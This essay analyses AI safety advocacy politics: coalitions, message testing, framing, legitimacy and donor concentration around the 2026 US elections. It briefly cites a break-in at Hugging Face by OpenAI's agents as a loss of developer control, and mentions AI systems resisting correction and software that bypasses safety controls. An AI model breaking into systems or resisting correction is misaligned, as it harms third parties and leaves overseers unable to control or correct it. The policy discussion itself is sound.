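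A broad agenda may have indirectly hurt efforts to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Kraus reports that some Republicans see "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, because the term sometimes includes misinformation, diversity and climate change. A narrower definition might have met less suspicion. But the administration also objected to restrictions on AI development in general, so it would probably have resisted strict rules however the term was defined.

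Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus treats this as part of the retreat from safety. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might instead welcome the change, since dropping those subjects could leave more attention for the remaining dangers.

### The agenda after the midterms

Data centres were a prominent issue in the American elections of November 2026, and AI politics could have narrowed to electricity bills and planning permits. In one exit poll, reported by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

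The proposals announced for the new Congress don't show catastrophic risk being pushed aside. Crowell & Moring expected the Democratic majorities to press for laws on data centres, frontier-model safety, cybersecurity, workers, civil rights and national security. The firm named three bills under data centres and, under frontier-model safety, described proposals from seven lawmakers or pairs of lawmakers, including the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The table gives the other five and one from the cybersecurity list.

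| Lawmaker | Main provisions on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Ro Khanna | No models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist |
| Ted Lieu | A technical means of shutting AI systems down, with federal power to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Abdul El-Sayed | A ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and an independent safety agency |
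| Mark Warner | Federal testing of models and a ban on software designed to bypass their safety controls |
| Scott Wiener | Independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection |
| Maria Cantwell | Prompt reports of lost control, dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe self-improvement |

Some politicians combined the two concerns. William Lawrence, a Democrat newly elected in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause on AI development. In his case, at least, the more popular issue of data centres didn't displace the call for a pause.

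But announcements take little effort, and a law firm has reason to warn its clients about demanding bills whether or not they are likely to pass. Floor votes are a better measure of effort, and by that measure data centres were ahead of safety. The Senate had voted to advance its bill on energy permits and electricity costs, while the FRONTIER Act had not reached the floor. However, some senators may have wanted the energy bill mainly for its changes to permitting, so the vote doesn't show that data centres drew effort away from safety.

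All six lawmakers in the table are Democrats, and their proposals range from reporting rules to outright bans. If each one builds a separate campaign, safety groups could spread their staff across several competing bills, which would dilute their agenda even if they never worked on anyone else's cause.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht wrote *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in 2025, when PauseAI's protests were attracting more money and attention. He believes that people who set out to create a mass movement for AI safety would lose control of it.

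1. Arguments about misuse and loss of control are too complicated to fill a mass movement, so its organisers will have to draw on worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies.
2. Members of a movement commit themselves to particular demands, and many will see a change of demand as betrayal.
3. Useful AI safety policy keeps changing as the technology does, so the demands will have to change.
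4. No visible measure of success would justify the changes. Road-safety campaigners can point to deaths when they move from seatbelts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.
5. The movement will therefore drift, and more popular causes close to safety will take it over.
6. Politicians will then be able to satisfy it with AI laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

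He adds that organised campaigning could make genuine public concern look manufactured and embarrass the experts who work with legislators.

The first step of the argument was more convincing in 2025 than after the 2026 election. Sanders, Khanna and El-Sayed now propose bans on superintelligence or self-improving AI, so some politicians evidently think they can win support with a direct message about control. Their proposals don't show that voters would join an organisation devoted to that issue.

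For the second step, Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. He thinks its supporters could not easily have moved to another issue, and points to the weak results of the UK Independence Party after the referendum. But Nigel Farage later rebuilt much of that support around immigration in a new party, Reform UK. Movements can change their demands, though Farage's success doesn't show that they can adopt the ones experts recommend.

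The third step holds better for technical details than for broad demands. Leicht argues that a movement built around a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would already be out of date, but the EU still uses that threshold. California's SB 1047 in 2024 and the FRONTIER Act two years later both included outside audits and incident reporting, so a movement could have campaigned for those measures throughout.

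Incident reports might also help with the fourth step by giving campaigners something to count. The count would be an imperfect measure, since the world could move closer to an uncontrollable system even in a year with few reported incidents.

The prediction of a takeover has the least direct support, because Strolovitch found neglect within organisations and Francis studied a funder, which has a kind of power that ordinary allies may lack. The earlier steps make drift plausible, but how likely it is depends on who runs the movement. The sixth step can happen without a takeover, because a politician who hears only that people want AI regulated can respond with whichever AI law is easiest to pass.

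Even if all six steps are right, other groups will shape AI law whether or not safety advocates join them. Unions, parents and opponents of data centres have already organised. Safety advocates would not prevent a popular movement with confused demands by staying out, and without them, nobody in that movement might ask for audits.

Suppose the laws such a movement wins would achieve 5% of the risk reduction a safety group wants if the group stayed out and 15% if it joined. Suppose also that the same staff could achieve 4% by working elsewhere. Joining would add 10 points, which is more than 4, so the group should join. If joining would raise the figure only to 7%, it would add 2 points, and the group should stay out. The choice depends on how much influence a small partner would have, and a place on a list of more than a hundred organisations may not bring much.

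Leicht accepts some cooperation. He recommends separate organisations for narrow constituencies, such as young people, workers or artists, that campaign on the AI issues closest to them. He praises Encode for pairing youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Such groups are probably harder to take over because their members want similar things. But the bargaining problem remains, since a youth organisation choosing between a clause on child protection and one on audits has an obvious reason to keep the first.

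### Safeguards

A safety group could protect its agenda with separate budgets, written minimum demands and rules for leaving the coalition. There is little evidence on how well these measures work, and researchers don't seem to have compared coalitions that use them with similar ones that don't.

A separate budget mainly guards against dilution. If six of a coalition's ten staff may work only on catastrophic risk, the coalition can't move them to chatbot issues during a busy month. The rule is easy to check, but it doesn't stop partners from trading away a clause those six people wrote.

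A written minimum is meant to address that problem. The group tells its partners in advance that it will oppose any bill without audits, which makes its threat to leave more believable. But it may then have to carry out the threat. Suppose the bill is worth 10 to the group with audits and 4 without, and would fail if the group left. Insisting on audits is then worthwhile only if the partners are more than 40% likely to give way. If the bill could pass without the group, the partners have much less reason to give way.

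The Garland Fund's history suggests that a rule written at the start may not last unless someone has both the power and the wish to enforce it. Charles Garland, who gave the money, told the board in 1922 not to use it to control the policy of any group it supported. Seven years later the board was designing its grantees' projects.

Keeping control of a board can be just as hard. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, recounts how William Z. Foster, a Communist organiser known for entering unions and progressive groups to take them over, joined the Fund's board. Roger Baldwin, who had helped create the Fund, tried to limit the number of Communists on the board, but Foster outmanoeuvred him, and Baldwin later sided with Foster. The grant to the NAACP survived their opposition by a single vote.

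Reserved places can also protect a neglected issue. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?* describes organisations that use special decision rules to reserve attention for worse-off members' issues and ensure that those members are represented on their boards and staff. A coalition could similarly require a vote on catastrophic risk before it endorses any bill. The paper describes these organisations' methods as good practice but does not measure how much they changed what the organisations achieved.

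The nearest historical parallel to an exit rule is expulsion. Witt notes that Brookwood Labor College expelled its Communists in 1932 and that the Southern Tenant Farmers Union did the same in 1934. These cases show that an organisation can break with a partner it distrusts, but not that doing so saves its original aims. A small safety group would usually have to leave rather than expel anyone, and it can keep working afterwards only if it has kept its own staff, donors and contacts in Congress.

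## What happens to the message when more harms are added

The public can misunderstand what a safety group wants even when the group keeps its own staff, donors and demands. Each harm the group adds to its message gives more people a reason to listen, but may also change what they think the campaign is about.

In June 2025 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued in Waging Nonviolence that complaints about AI were scattered and local and had not joined up as complaints about the climate had. By April 2026 the British think tank IPPR saw "a growing anti-AI coalition", in a press release that Wired-Gov republished. Its examples were protests over extreme risks, copyright disputes, children's safety and a movement called QuitGPT. These causes all target AI, but it isn't obvious what message they could share.

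### Four ways to connect a message with an audience

Sociologists use "frame" to mean a movement's account of what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), by David Snow and colleagues, describes four ways organisers connect their frame with what potential supporters already think. The sentences about AI in the table are invented.

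| Process | What organisers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame bridging | Reach people who hold a compatible view but have no link to the movement | "You have spent years keeping dangerous pathogens away from terrorists, and AI could soon help terrorists make their own." |
| Frame amplification | Strengthen a value or belief that people already hold | "Humans should decide humanity's future." |
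| Frame extension | Widen the account of the problem to include matters that potential allies already care about | "Safe AI also means secure jobs and lower electricity bills." |
| Frame transformation | Change how people understand the problem | "You worry about who will control advanced AI, but perhaps nobody will." |

Only frame extension adds causes to the campaign. A group worried about catastrophe can therefore try three other ways of finding new supporters before it takes on anyone else's issue. One of these, transformation, is probably slow because it asks people to change their minds.

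Snow and colleagues warned that a movement can overextend its frame. For example, a resident who joined an AI safety campaign over electricity bills may leave once the council has rejected the local data centre, and a member who joined out of worry about extinction may wonder why the newsletter is about water use. The campaign also has to do some work on each cause it adds, or its new recruits will reasonably conclude that it only used the cause to recruit them.

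### Alliances around an ambiguous word

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, introduced the term "conflationary alliance" in 2023 for an alliance of people who unite around a word they understand differently. His main example was "consciousness". He had asked people what they meant by it, and they gave many different answers but tended to agree that it was valuable. The ambiguity helps hold such an alliance together, so its members have a reason not to ask each other what they mean.

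A conflationary alliance differs from one like PauseAI US, whose members have different worries but support the same demand. One way to detect a conflationary alliance is to ask whether its members would agree on what counts as winning. If Congress required age checks for chatbots, a child-safety group could call that a victory for AI safety, but a group worried about extinction could not. By this test, an alliance for "AI safety" is conflationary unless its members agree on a definition or a demand.

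Stronger words don't always help. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that people on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them. The Great American AI Act counted a risk of killing more than 50 people as catastrophic. Two people can therefore agree that catastrophic risk matters while one is thinking of a bad industrial accident and the other of human extinction.

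"Superintelligence" is a clearer term. Most people who campaign on it mean AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon could probably agree on whether a particular system qualified, even though they disagree about who should stop companies from building one. But the word doesn't identify which training run would produce such a system, so an alliance against superintelligence could still break up when legislators have to choose a threshold. Some who signed its petition may also have pictured only a better chatbot.

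### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some researchers who work on AI's present harms argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Some supporters of broad campaigns hope that people who start by worrying about chatbots or jobs will come to worry about extinction too. Evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms doesn't show whether that hope is realistic.

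The best evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

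The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
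| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(An asterisk marks a result that stayed significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many hypotheses. A dash means that the experiment has no reported estimate for that rating.)

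The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about anything else. If talk of extinction distracted people from other harms, the last three rows should all contain negative numbers, but only one does. That effect narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger experiment a month later.

This is good evidence about how individuals react to a few headlines, but most versions of the distraction argument are about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They doubt several of these links. For instance, ChatGPT's success could explain both the rise in investment and the rise in worry. (One of them, Risto Uuk,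 works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.)

Survey participants can worry about extinction and present harms at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing on AI has to choose a subject. Researchers would have to study legislators' calendars, news coverage or grants to find out whether attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms in settings like these.

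### Whether talk of present harms changes concern about extinction

Researchers who test campaign messages have mostly asked which ones make people willing to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

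Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. The abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

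The method makes people choose between messages, which ranks the messages clearly but can make small differences look large. If everyone rated a message about jobs 7 out of 10 for persuasiveness and a message about extinction 6, the extinction message would lose every direct comparison despite being nearly as persuasive.

The themes also split catastrophic risk into extinction and weapons of mass destruction, which belong there because an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon could cause mass death. The weapons theme got a middling result overall, but Trump voters and the oldest respondents liked it most. A campaign that needs Republican senators might do better with it than with extinction or inequality.

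Social Change Lab later ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments with 3,467 people. According to ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, the argument about AI's environmental effects was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower and extinction came last. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the Lab said it also planned to record actions such as signing a petition, but the published ranking measures only willingness. The proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent funders, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the trial.

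Extinction did badly in both tests, but jobs came first in the October test and well down the list in the other. One explanation is that the October test had no environmental theme, so jobs had less competition. A campaign therefore can't choose the best message from either ranking without checking which other messages were tested.

Other experiments also raise doubts about jobs as a message. In *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026), people in Britain and the United States read either that AI replaces jobs or that it creates them. Those who read that it replaces jobs were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed something similar in their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues conclude in *Why Artificial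 Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), based on an experiment with 11,418 people in three countries, that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

None of this shows whether a message about children or data centres makes people more or less worried about extinction. The October test and Social Change Lab's ranking both compare messages by how far people say they would act, and neither measures support for a particular policy. Hoes and Gilardi provide some indirect evidence. They found statistically that people see existential and immediate risks as separate concerns, so raising concern about one probably doesn't automatically raise concern about the other.

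A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show some people a story about a chatbot harming a child and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups how worried they are about losing control of AI and whether they would support licences for training advanced models.

### Where extinction ranks among public concerns

Extinction usually ranks low among AI harms. The reason seems to be that the public doubts AI will cause a catastrophe. In Hoes and Gilardi's June 2024 experiment, people rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones and thought AI less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. A campaign could address this doubt with evidence, and would be in a worse position if people believed in the danger but didn't care about it.

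In a June 2025 survey reported by Trippenbach and colleagues, about 2,000 people in each of five countries also considered AI in general less important than problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. That may be out of date in the United States. In the November 2026 exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were at least a major factor in their vote, though the question didn't separate concern about extinction from concern about electricity bills.

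A March 2026 poll accompanying *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* asked 1,004 likely American voters about policies. The wording matters because some questions offered a choice between two positions.

| Policy | Support | Alternative or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Protect children and families from AI "designed to create emotional attachment or dependency" | 73% | 15% would let AI serve as tutor, coach or companion "without strict limits" |
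| Make AI companies legally responsible for harms, with clear standards and real oversight | 72% | 15% preferred a narrow focus on negligence and fraud, with light oversight |
| Prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that companies can develop it safely | 69% | 9% disagreed |

Support for the ban on superintelligence was only four points below support for protecting children, even though extinction comes last when researchers ask people what would make them act. People can support a precaution against something they think is unlikely, just as they insure a house they don't expect to burn down.

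However, the campaign behind the Declaration published this poll, and its wording favours the campaign. Few people would choose "without strict limits" for a product aimed at children. The question on superintelligence also mentions safety and scientific agreement but no drawback, such as delayed medical research. And because people could support all three policies, their answers don't show which one they would give up if Congress could pass only two.

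### The case for starting from concrete harms

Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for starting with harms people already recognise. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they may dismiss a warning about extinction soon after it catches their attention. They also underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of rapid progress seem unrealistic. By contrast, they remember information that relates to their own lives and judge events as more likely when they can easily think of an example. A parent can imagine a child becoming dependent on a chatbot without knowing anything about machine learning. The researchers acknowledge that these theories come from other fields and that they have no direct experiments on AI.

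The paper also reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero through the 2023 open letter and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. This fits the paper's argument, but search data are volatile, and a rise after a single news story is weak evidence of lasting interest.

Their larger claim is that laws prompted by present harms can also reduce catastrophic risk. Legislators who respond to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety testing before release, outside audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. All of these could later apply to more dangerous systems. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that legislators might stop at age restrictions or content warnings. Such measures could satisfy the public without creating any ability to regulate advanced AI.

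How much a rule written for one harm helps with another depends on its details. A test of how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager takes place shortly before or after the product's release. A model that could escape its developer's control might do so before any release, so a test at that stage would come too late. A whistleblower law transfers more easily, as long as it protects employees who report any serious danger, not just harm to users.

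### The case against present-day examples

Some people who work on AI safety think present-day examples mislead audiences about future AI. Someone who hears mainly about chatbots may imagine future AI as a slightly better chatbot and so see no need for drastic measures. Labels, parental controls and better testing are sensible responses to a flawed product. An international agreement to stop training more capable models makes sense only to someone who also accepts that AI companies are trying to build systems far more capable than people, that nobody knows how to control such systems reliably, and that competition makes it hard for one company or country to stop alone.

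On this view, a large coalition helps only if it demands measures that would work. If the necessary measures are drastic, politicians won't adopt them until they understand the danger accurately, and a coalition that demands something else doesn't help them do that.

The objection is plausible, but the message tests don't measure what people picture when they hear a message. The objection also applies to some examples more than others. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved a loss of control by their developer, unlike a story about a chatbot flattering a lonely teenager. It is also concrete, because it was recent and had an identifiable victim. A campaign could use cases like this to make the danger vivid without suggesting that the problem is bad product design.

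Campaigners may also be able to make a distant risk feel closer. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with reading a standard short scenario, this made the risks feel closer by a little over a third of a standard deviation. But feeling closer to a risk didn't reliably change people's views on policy. Compared with the same scenario, the stories shifted attitudes to satellite security by about half a standard deviation and attitudes to science funding by much less. The experiment didn't cover AI catastrophe, so it shows only that a message can change how distant a risk feels.

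The choice between the two approaches also depends on what people ask for when they act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about children persuades 100 of every 1,000 people to write to their representative, and 15 of those 100 ask for audits of frontier developers. A message about extinction persuades only 30, but 24 of them ask for audits, so it produces more letters about audits. If the message about children had ended with a clear request for audits, and 40 of the 100 had repeated it, that message would have produced more. A ranking of messages by willingness to act misses this because it counts every letter equally, whatever the letter asks for.

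ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* shows that a narrow message can include a policy demand. It warns that AI threatens human extinction and calls for binding government rules against developing dangerous models. More than 200,000 people have signed it, but it doesn't define "dangerous", so signatories could support anything from a licence requirement to a complete ban.

### From a slogan to a demand

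A march in London on 28 February 2026 shows what can happen between a broad slogan and a policy. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, took part in equal numbers. It counts about 300 marchers and calls the event a success for cooperation between two camps that had long opposed each other. (A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) put the crowd in the thousands.)

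MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the marchers wanted AI to be "made safe, and democratically controlled by the public". They asked the government to back binding citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out the assemblies' decisions. They also called for stronger safeguards on advanced AI and a global pause on frontier research. The table compares the two halves of the slogan with these three demands and three other policies that people in AI coalitions often want.

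| Policy | Does "made safe" support it? | Does "democratically controlled" support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding citizens' assemblies (demanded) | No, since an assembly could choose a risky policy | Yes, although a regulator answerable to Parliament might also count |
| Stronger safeguards on advanced AI (demanded) | Yes, but it doesn't identify which ones | Only if the public chooses them |
| Global pause on frontier research (demanded) | Only if nothing milder would make AI safe | Only if the public chooses it, in many countries |
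| Outside audits of frontier developers | Yes, if audits find real dangers | Partly, if the public can see the results |
| Age limits for chatbots | Yes, for someone thinking of children | Only if the public chooses them |
| A ban on new data centres | Weakly, since companies could build elsewhere | Only if local people have the final decision |

The slogan gives at least some support to nearly everything in the table, so a minister could agree with it and then introduce age limits. The marchers could complain that they had asked for more, but only by pointing to their list of demands. If newspapers printed only the slogan, most readers wouldn't know that the minister had ignored the list.

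Two of the demands could also conflict. Suppose a citizens' assembly heard from both sides and voted for faster research in the hope of new medicines. The government couldn't both carry out that decision and support a global pause. PauseAI would have to choose between the two halves of its slogan, while a group that cared mainly about public control could accept the result.

Even the word "pause" seems to have meant different things to different marchers. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer described the mood as "a collective intake of breath", which could mean only time for the public to think. A voluntary delay of a few months might satisfy someone who wanted that, but not PauseAI, which wants governments to enforce a halt. An enforced pause on frontier research would leave today's chatbots and hiring software in use, so it would do little about the harms that most concern Pull the Plug's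 supporters.

The assemblies are the easiest demand for both groups to support, because the groups don't have to agree beforehand on what an assembly should decide. That makes the demand useful for keeping both groups in the same march. But PauseAI would still have to persuade the assembly's members that frontier research should stop, which would take a much more specific argument than the slogan.

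## Whether breadth answers the charge that AI safety is an elite project

A citizens' assembly would give ordinary people a say over AI, which a few companies control. Some critics say the campaign against catastrophic risk has the same defect, because a small and privileged group runs it. One argument for a broad coalition is that alliances with unions, parents and churches would answer this criticism.

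### What the critics say

The simplest charge is that a few rich people pay for the field. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen describes a "well-funded, well-connected group" that increasingly sets the terms of debate. Chen is policy director of Data & Society, an American institute that studies the social effects of technology.

The charge that AI safety is an elite project is largely accurate. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Political money is concentrated too. In June 2026 Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network, announced that it had raised $80 million. Half came from Anthropic, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Axios' *AI influence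 network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) notes that federal election law doesn't require the group to report its donors, so the public may never learn who gave the rest.

The other side depends on a few donors as well. Leading the Future's committees had raised $75.8 million by about July 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a project that tracks technology money in politics. Most of it came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. But depending on a few donors is more awkward for safety groups, because they claim to defend everyone's interests.

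Critics also say the field's members are too alike. Transformer describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly male and nearly all white, and reports that few women work in the field, particularly in technical roles. One protest is weak evidence about a whole field, but in a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, "being too insular" was among the mistakes they mentioned most. Narrow membership can also lead a group to misjudge what other people care about. A 2025 poll found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

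How narrow the field looks depends on who counts as a member. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with faulty or unusual data, an ordinary engineering problem, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as a project about extinction may exclude researchers who work on it for other reasons. But their review left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The review shows that many kinds of researcher work on safety, but it is little evidence of who lobbies Congress.

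A more serious charge is that warnings about catastrophe help AI companies. Chen reports that some critics think the people issuing these warnings are distracting the public from their own business interest in AI. In the survey of experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

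Large AI companies could gain from a safety law that burdens smaller rivals, but not all of them seem to want one, since OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed California's SB 1047. The charge of self-interest fits Anthropic better, because it supports some regulation.

The last charge is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms. Transformer quotes the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying that the dominant discourse often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms to marginalised communities. Experiments with news headlines found no such distraction among individual readers, but they couldn't show whether it happens in legislatures or foundations.

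None of these charges shows that the danger isn't real, since rich people can be right about a risk. But legislators who can't judge the technical arguments may reasonably consider who is making them and with whose money.

### Participation, results and resemblance

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision they disagree with. A decision has input legitimacy if the people it affects took part in making it, and output legitimacy if it works well for them. Both are different from what the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called descriptive representation, in which representatives share characteristics such as sex, race or occupation with the people they represent.

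Suppose a government has to decide whether to license the training of advanced AI models.

- Ten experts write a rule in private that prevents a disaster. The rule has output legitimacy, but the public took no part in it.
- A citizens' assembly chosen by lot rejects licences, and a disaster follows. The decision had input legitimacy and a terrible result.
- A commission that mirrors the population holds hearings, but the minister ignores it. It resembles the public without giving anyone a say.

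Many people who work on AI safety could defend their position by pointing to results, since preventing a catastrophe would benefit everyone. But nobody can observe a disaster that a law prevented, so critics have to take much of that benefit on trust. Participation therefore matters more than it would for a policy with visible results.

An advocacy group also needs less input legitimacy than a regulator, because it can't make anyone obey it. Ten people may ask Congress for anything they like, and elected legislators decide whether to act on it. This defence is weaker when the ten can spend millions on elections or draft a bill that few legislators understand.

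### Which charges wider alliances can answer

"Breadth" could mean any of the changes in the table, and each would answer different charges.

| Change | A few donors pay | Members are too alike | The agenda serves AI companies | It neglects present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions and churches endorse the group's bill | No | In appearance only | A little, if they would have refused to endorse a bill that favoured companies | No |
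| Partners vote on the bill's contents | No | Yes | Yes, if the partners are independent of the companies | Yes, if they use their votes for this |
| The bill includes partners' issues | No | No | Only if the additions restrict companies | Yes |
| The group hires more varied staff | No | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the staff can change priorities |
| Thousands of members pay most of the budget | Yes | Depends on who joins | Largely, if it stops taking company money | Depends on what members want |

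(These are judgements about what each change could do, not findings.)

Recruiting endorsements is probably the easiest of these changes, but it does the least to answer the charges. Adding a chapter on chatbots and children does more for people AI already harms, though a donor could pay for that too. Only a change in funding answers the complaint about donors, and that would be hard to achieve. Membership fees of $50 a year from 100,000 people would raise $5 million, a sixteenth of what Public First Action had raised by June.

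Giving partners a vote answers more of the charge than listing their names does, but the safety group can then no longer guarantee that the coalition will keep its main demand. Suppose a coalition lists 40 organisations, and a committee of five people from safety groups writes its demands. The other organisations have supplied only their names. If they held three of the five seats, they could drop outside audits in favour of something their members care about more.

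### McCoy's case for organised constituencies

Alex McCoy of Humans First bases his case for alliances on more than the industry's power. His argument has roughly four steps.

1. The cause is too weak to beat the industry without allies.
2. Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the result.
3. The people most affected by a problem will fight hardest, so a campaign should put them at its centre.
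4. Jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres are "symptoms" of one disease. Billionaire investors and executives are gaining enormous power without being accountable to anyone, and extinction risk comes from the same source.

The first two steps are about winning, so they would hold even if nobody thought AI safety was elitist. The third is partly about winning too. McCoy says organisers put affected people first because they fight hardest, not as "virtue signaling". But the third step also concerns legitimacy, since a worker who has lost a job to AI has a claim to be heard that a researcher can't gain by caring about workers.

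This step is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. When a disaster threatens everyone, no group is obviously the most affected, and the people who would suffer most may not know it until it is too late. A campaign led by people AI already harms would probably concentrate on those harms.

The fourth step is meant to solve this problem by giving everyone the same opponent. This works for some remedies, such as independent oversight of AI companies, which would make their executives more accountable and could also reduce the risk of losing control of a model. But accountability does not guarantee safety. A publicly owned laboratory under close democratic supervision could still build a system nobody knows how to control, and a tax on AI profits would reduce inequality without making any model safer. People may therefore unite around McCoy's diagnosis and still want different laws.

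John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, proposes something less demanding. He told Transformer he wants "an army of surrogates", regular people who would talk about AI in their own communities. This would make the messengers more like the public, but it wouldn't necessarily give them a say in what the movement asks for.

### When breadth looks bought

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign organised by a company or donor as if it had grown from public concern. Safety groups that fund partners to broaden their coalition can be accused of this even if the partners are sincere. Suppose a foundation gives a parents' group $500,000 to work on AI, and the group then backs audits of frontier developers. The parents may have wanted audits all along, but outsiders can't tell from this alone. They would have more reason to believe it if the group had backed audits before the grant, or if it sometimes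 disagreed with the foundation in public.

Breadth is also easy to claim. After the New York primary discussed below, Leading the Future said it was "building a broad coalition at the federal and state levels". Both spending networks have a lead committee, one committee for Democrats, one for Republicans and a non-profit that need not name its donors. Supporting candidates from both parties broadens the range of people a network helps, but it doesn't change who funds the network. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) reports that Public First's committee for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.7 million by September 2026, about 94% of it from other parts of the same network.

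### Chen's reason for refusing the banner

Some of the partners who could best answer the charge of elitism don't want to join a broad coalition. Chen wrote his essay in November 2023, days after President Biden's executive order on AI. The order combined technical rules for frontier models with measures on AI's effects in housing, work and education, and many groups applauded it. Chen agreed that uniting the two camps under "safe AI" was smart politics, but he urged people who care about present harms to "resist the broad political banner".

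Chen feared that the word "safety" would limit what reformers could ask for. As evidence, he cited a historical parallel from Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by defining a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers ended up working to modernise the police, and the changes later helped prisons grow. Chen thought AI campaigners could likewise end up with audits and reporting duties while companies kept collecting people's data and weakening workers.

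The parallel shows how this could happen, but policing and AI differ too much for it to show how likely that is. As Chen expected, American frontier laws since then largely require companies to publish plans and report incidents. But stronger proposals failed partly because companies fought them, and the word "safety" may have had little to do with it. State laws on privacy and discrimination have also continued alongside the frontier laws.

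A safety group would find it difficult to answer Chen's objection with concessions. It could offer him a chapter on workers, but he objects to putting workers' problems under the heading of safety at all. He also regards routine audits, a major goal of many safety groups, as a poor substitute for structural change.

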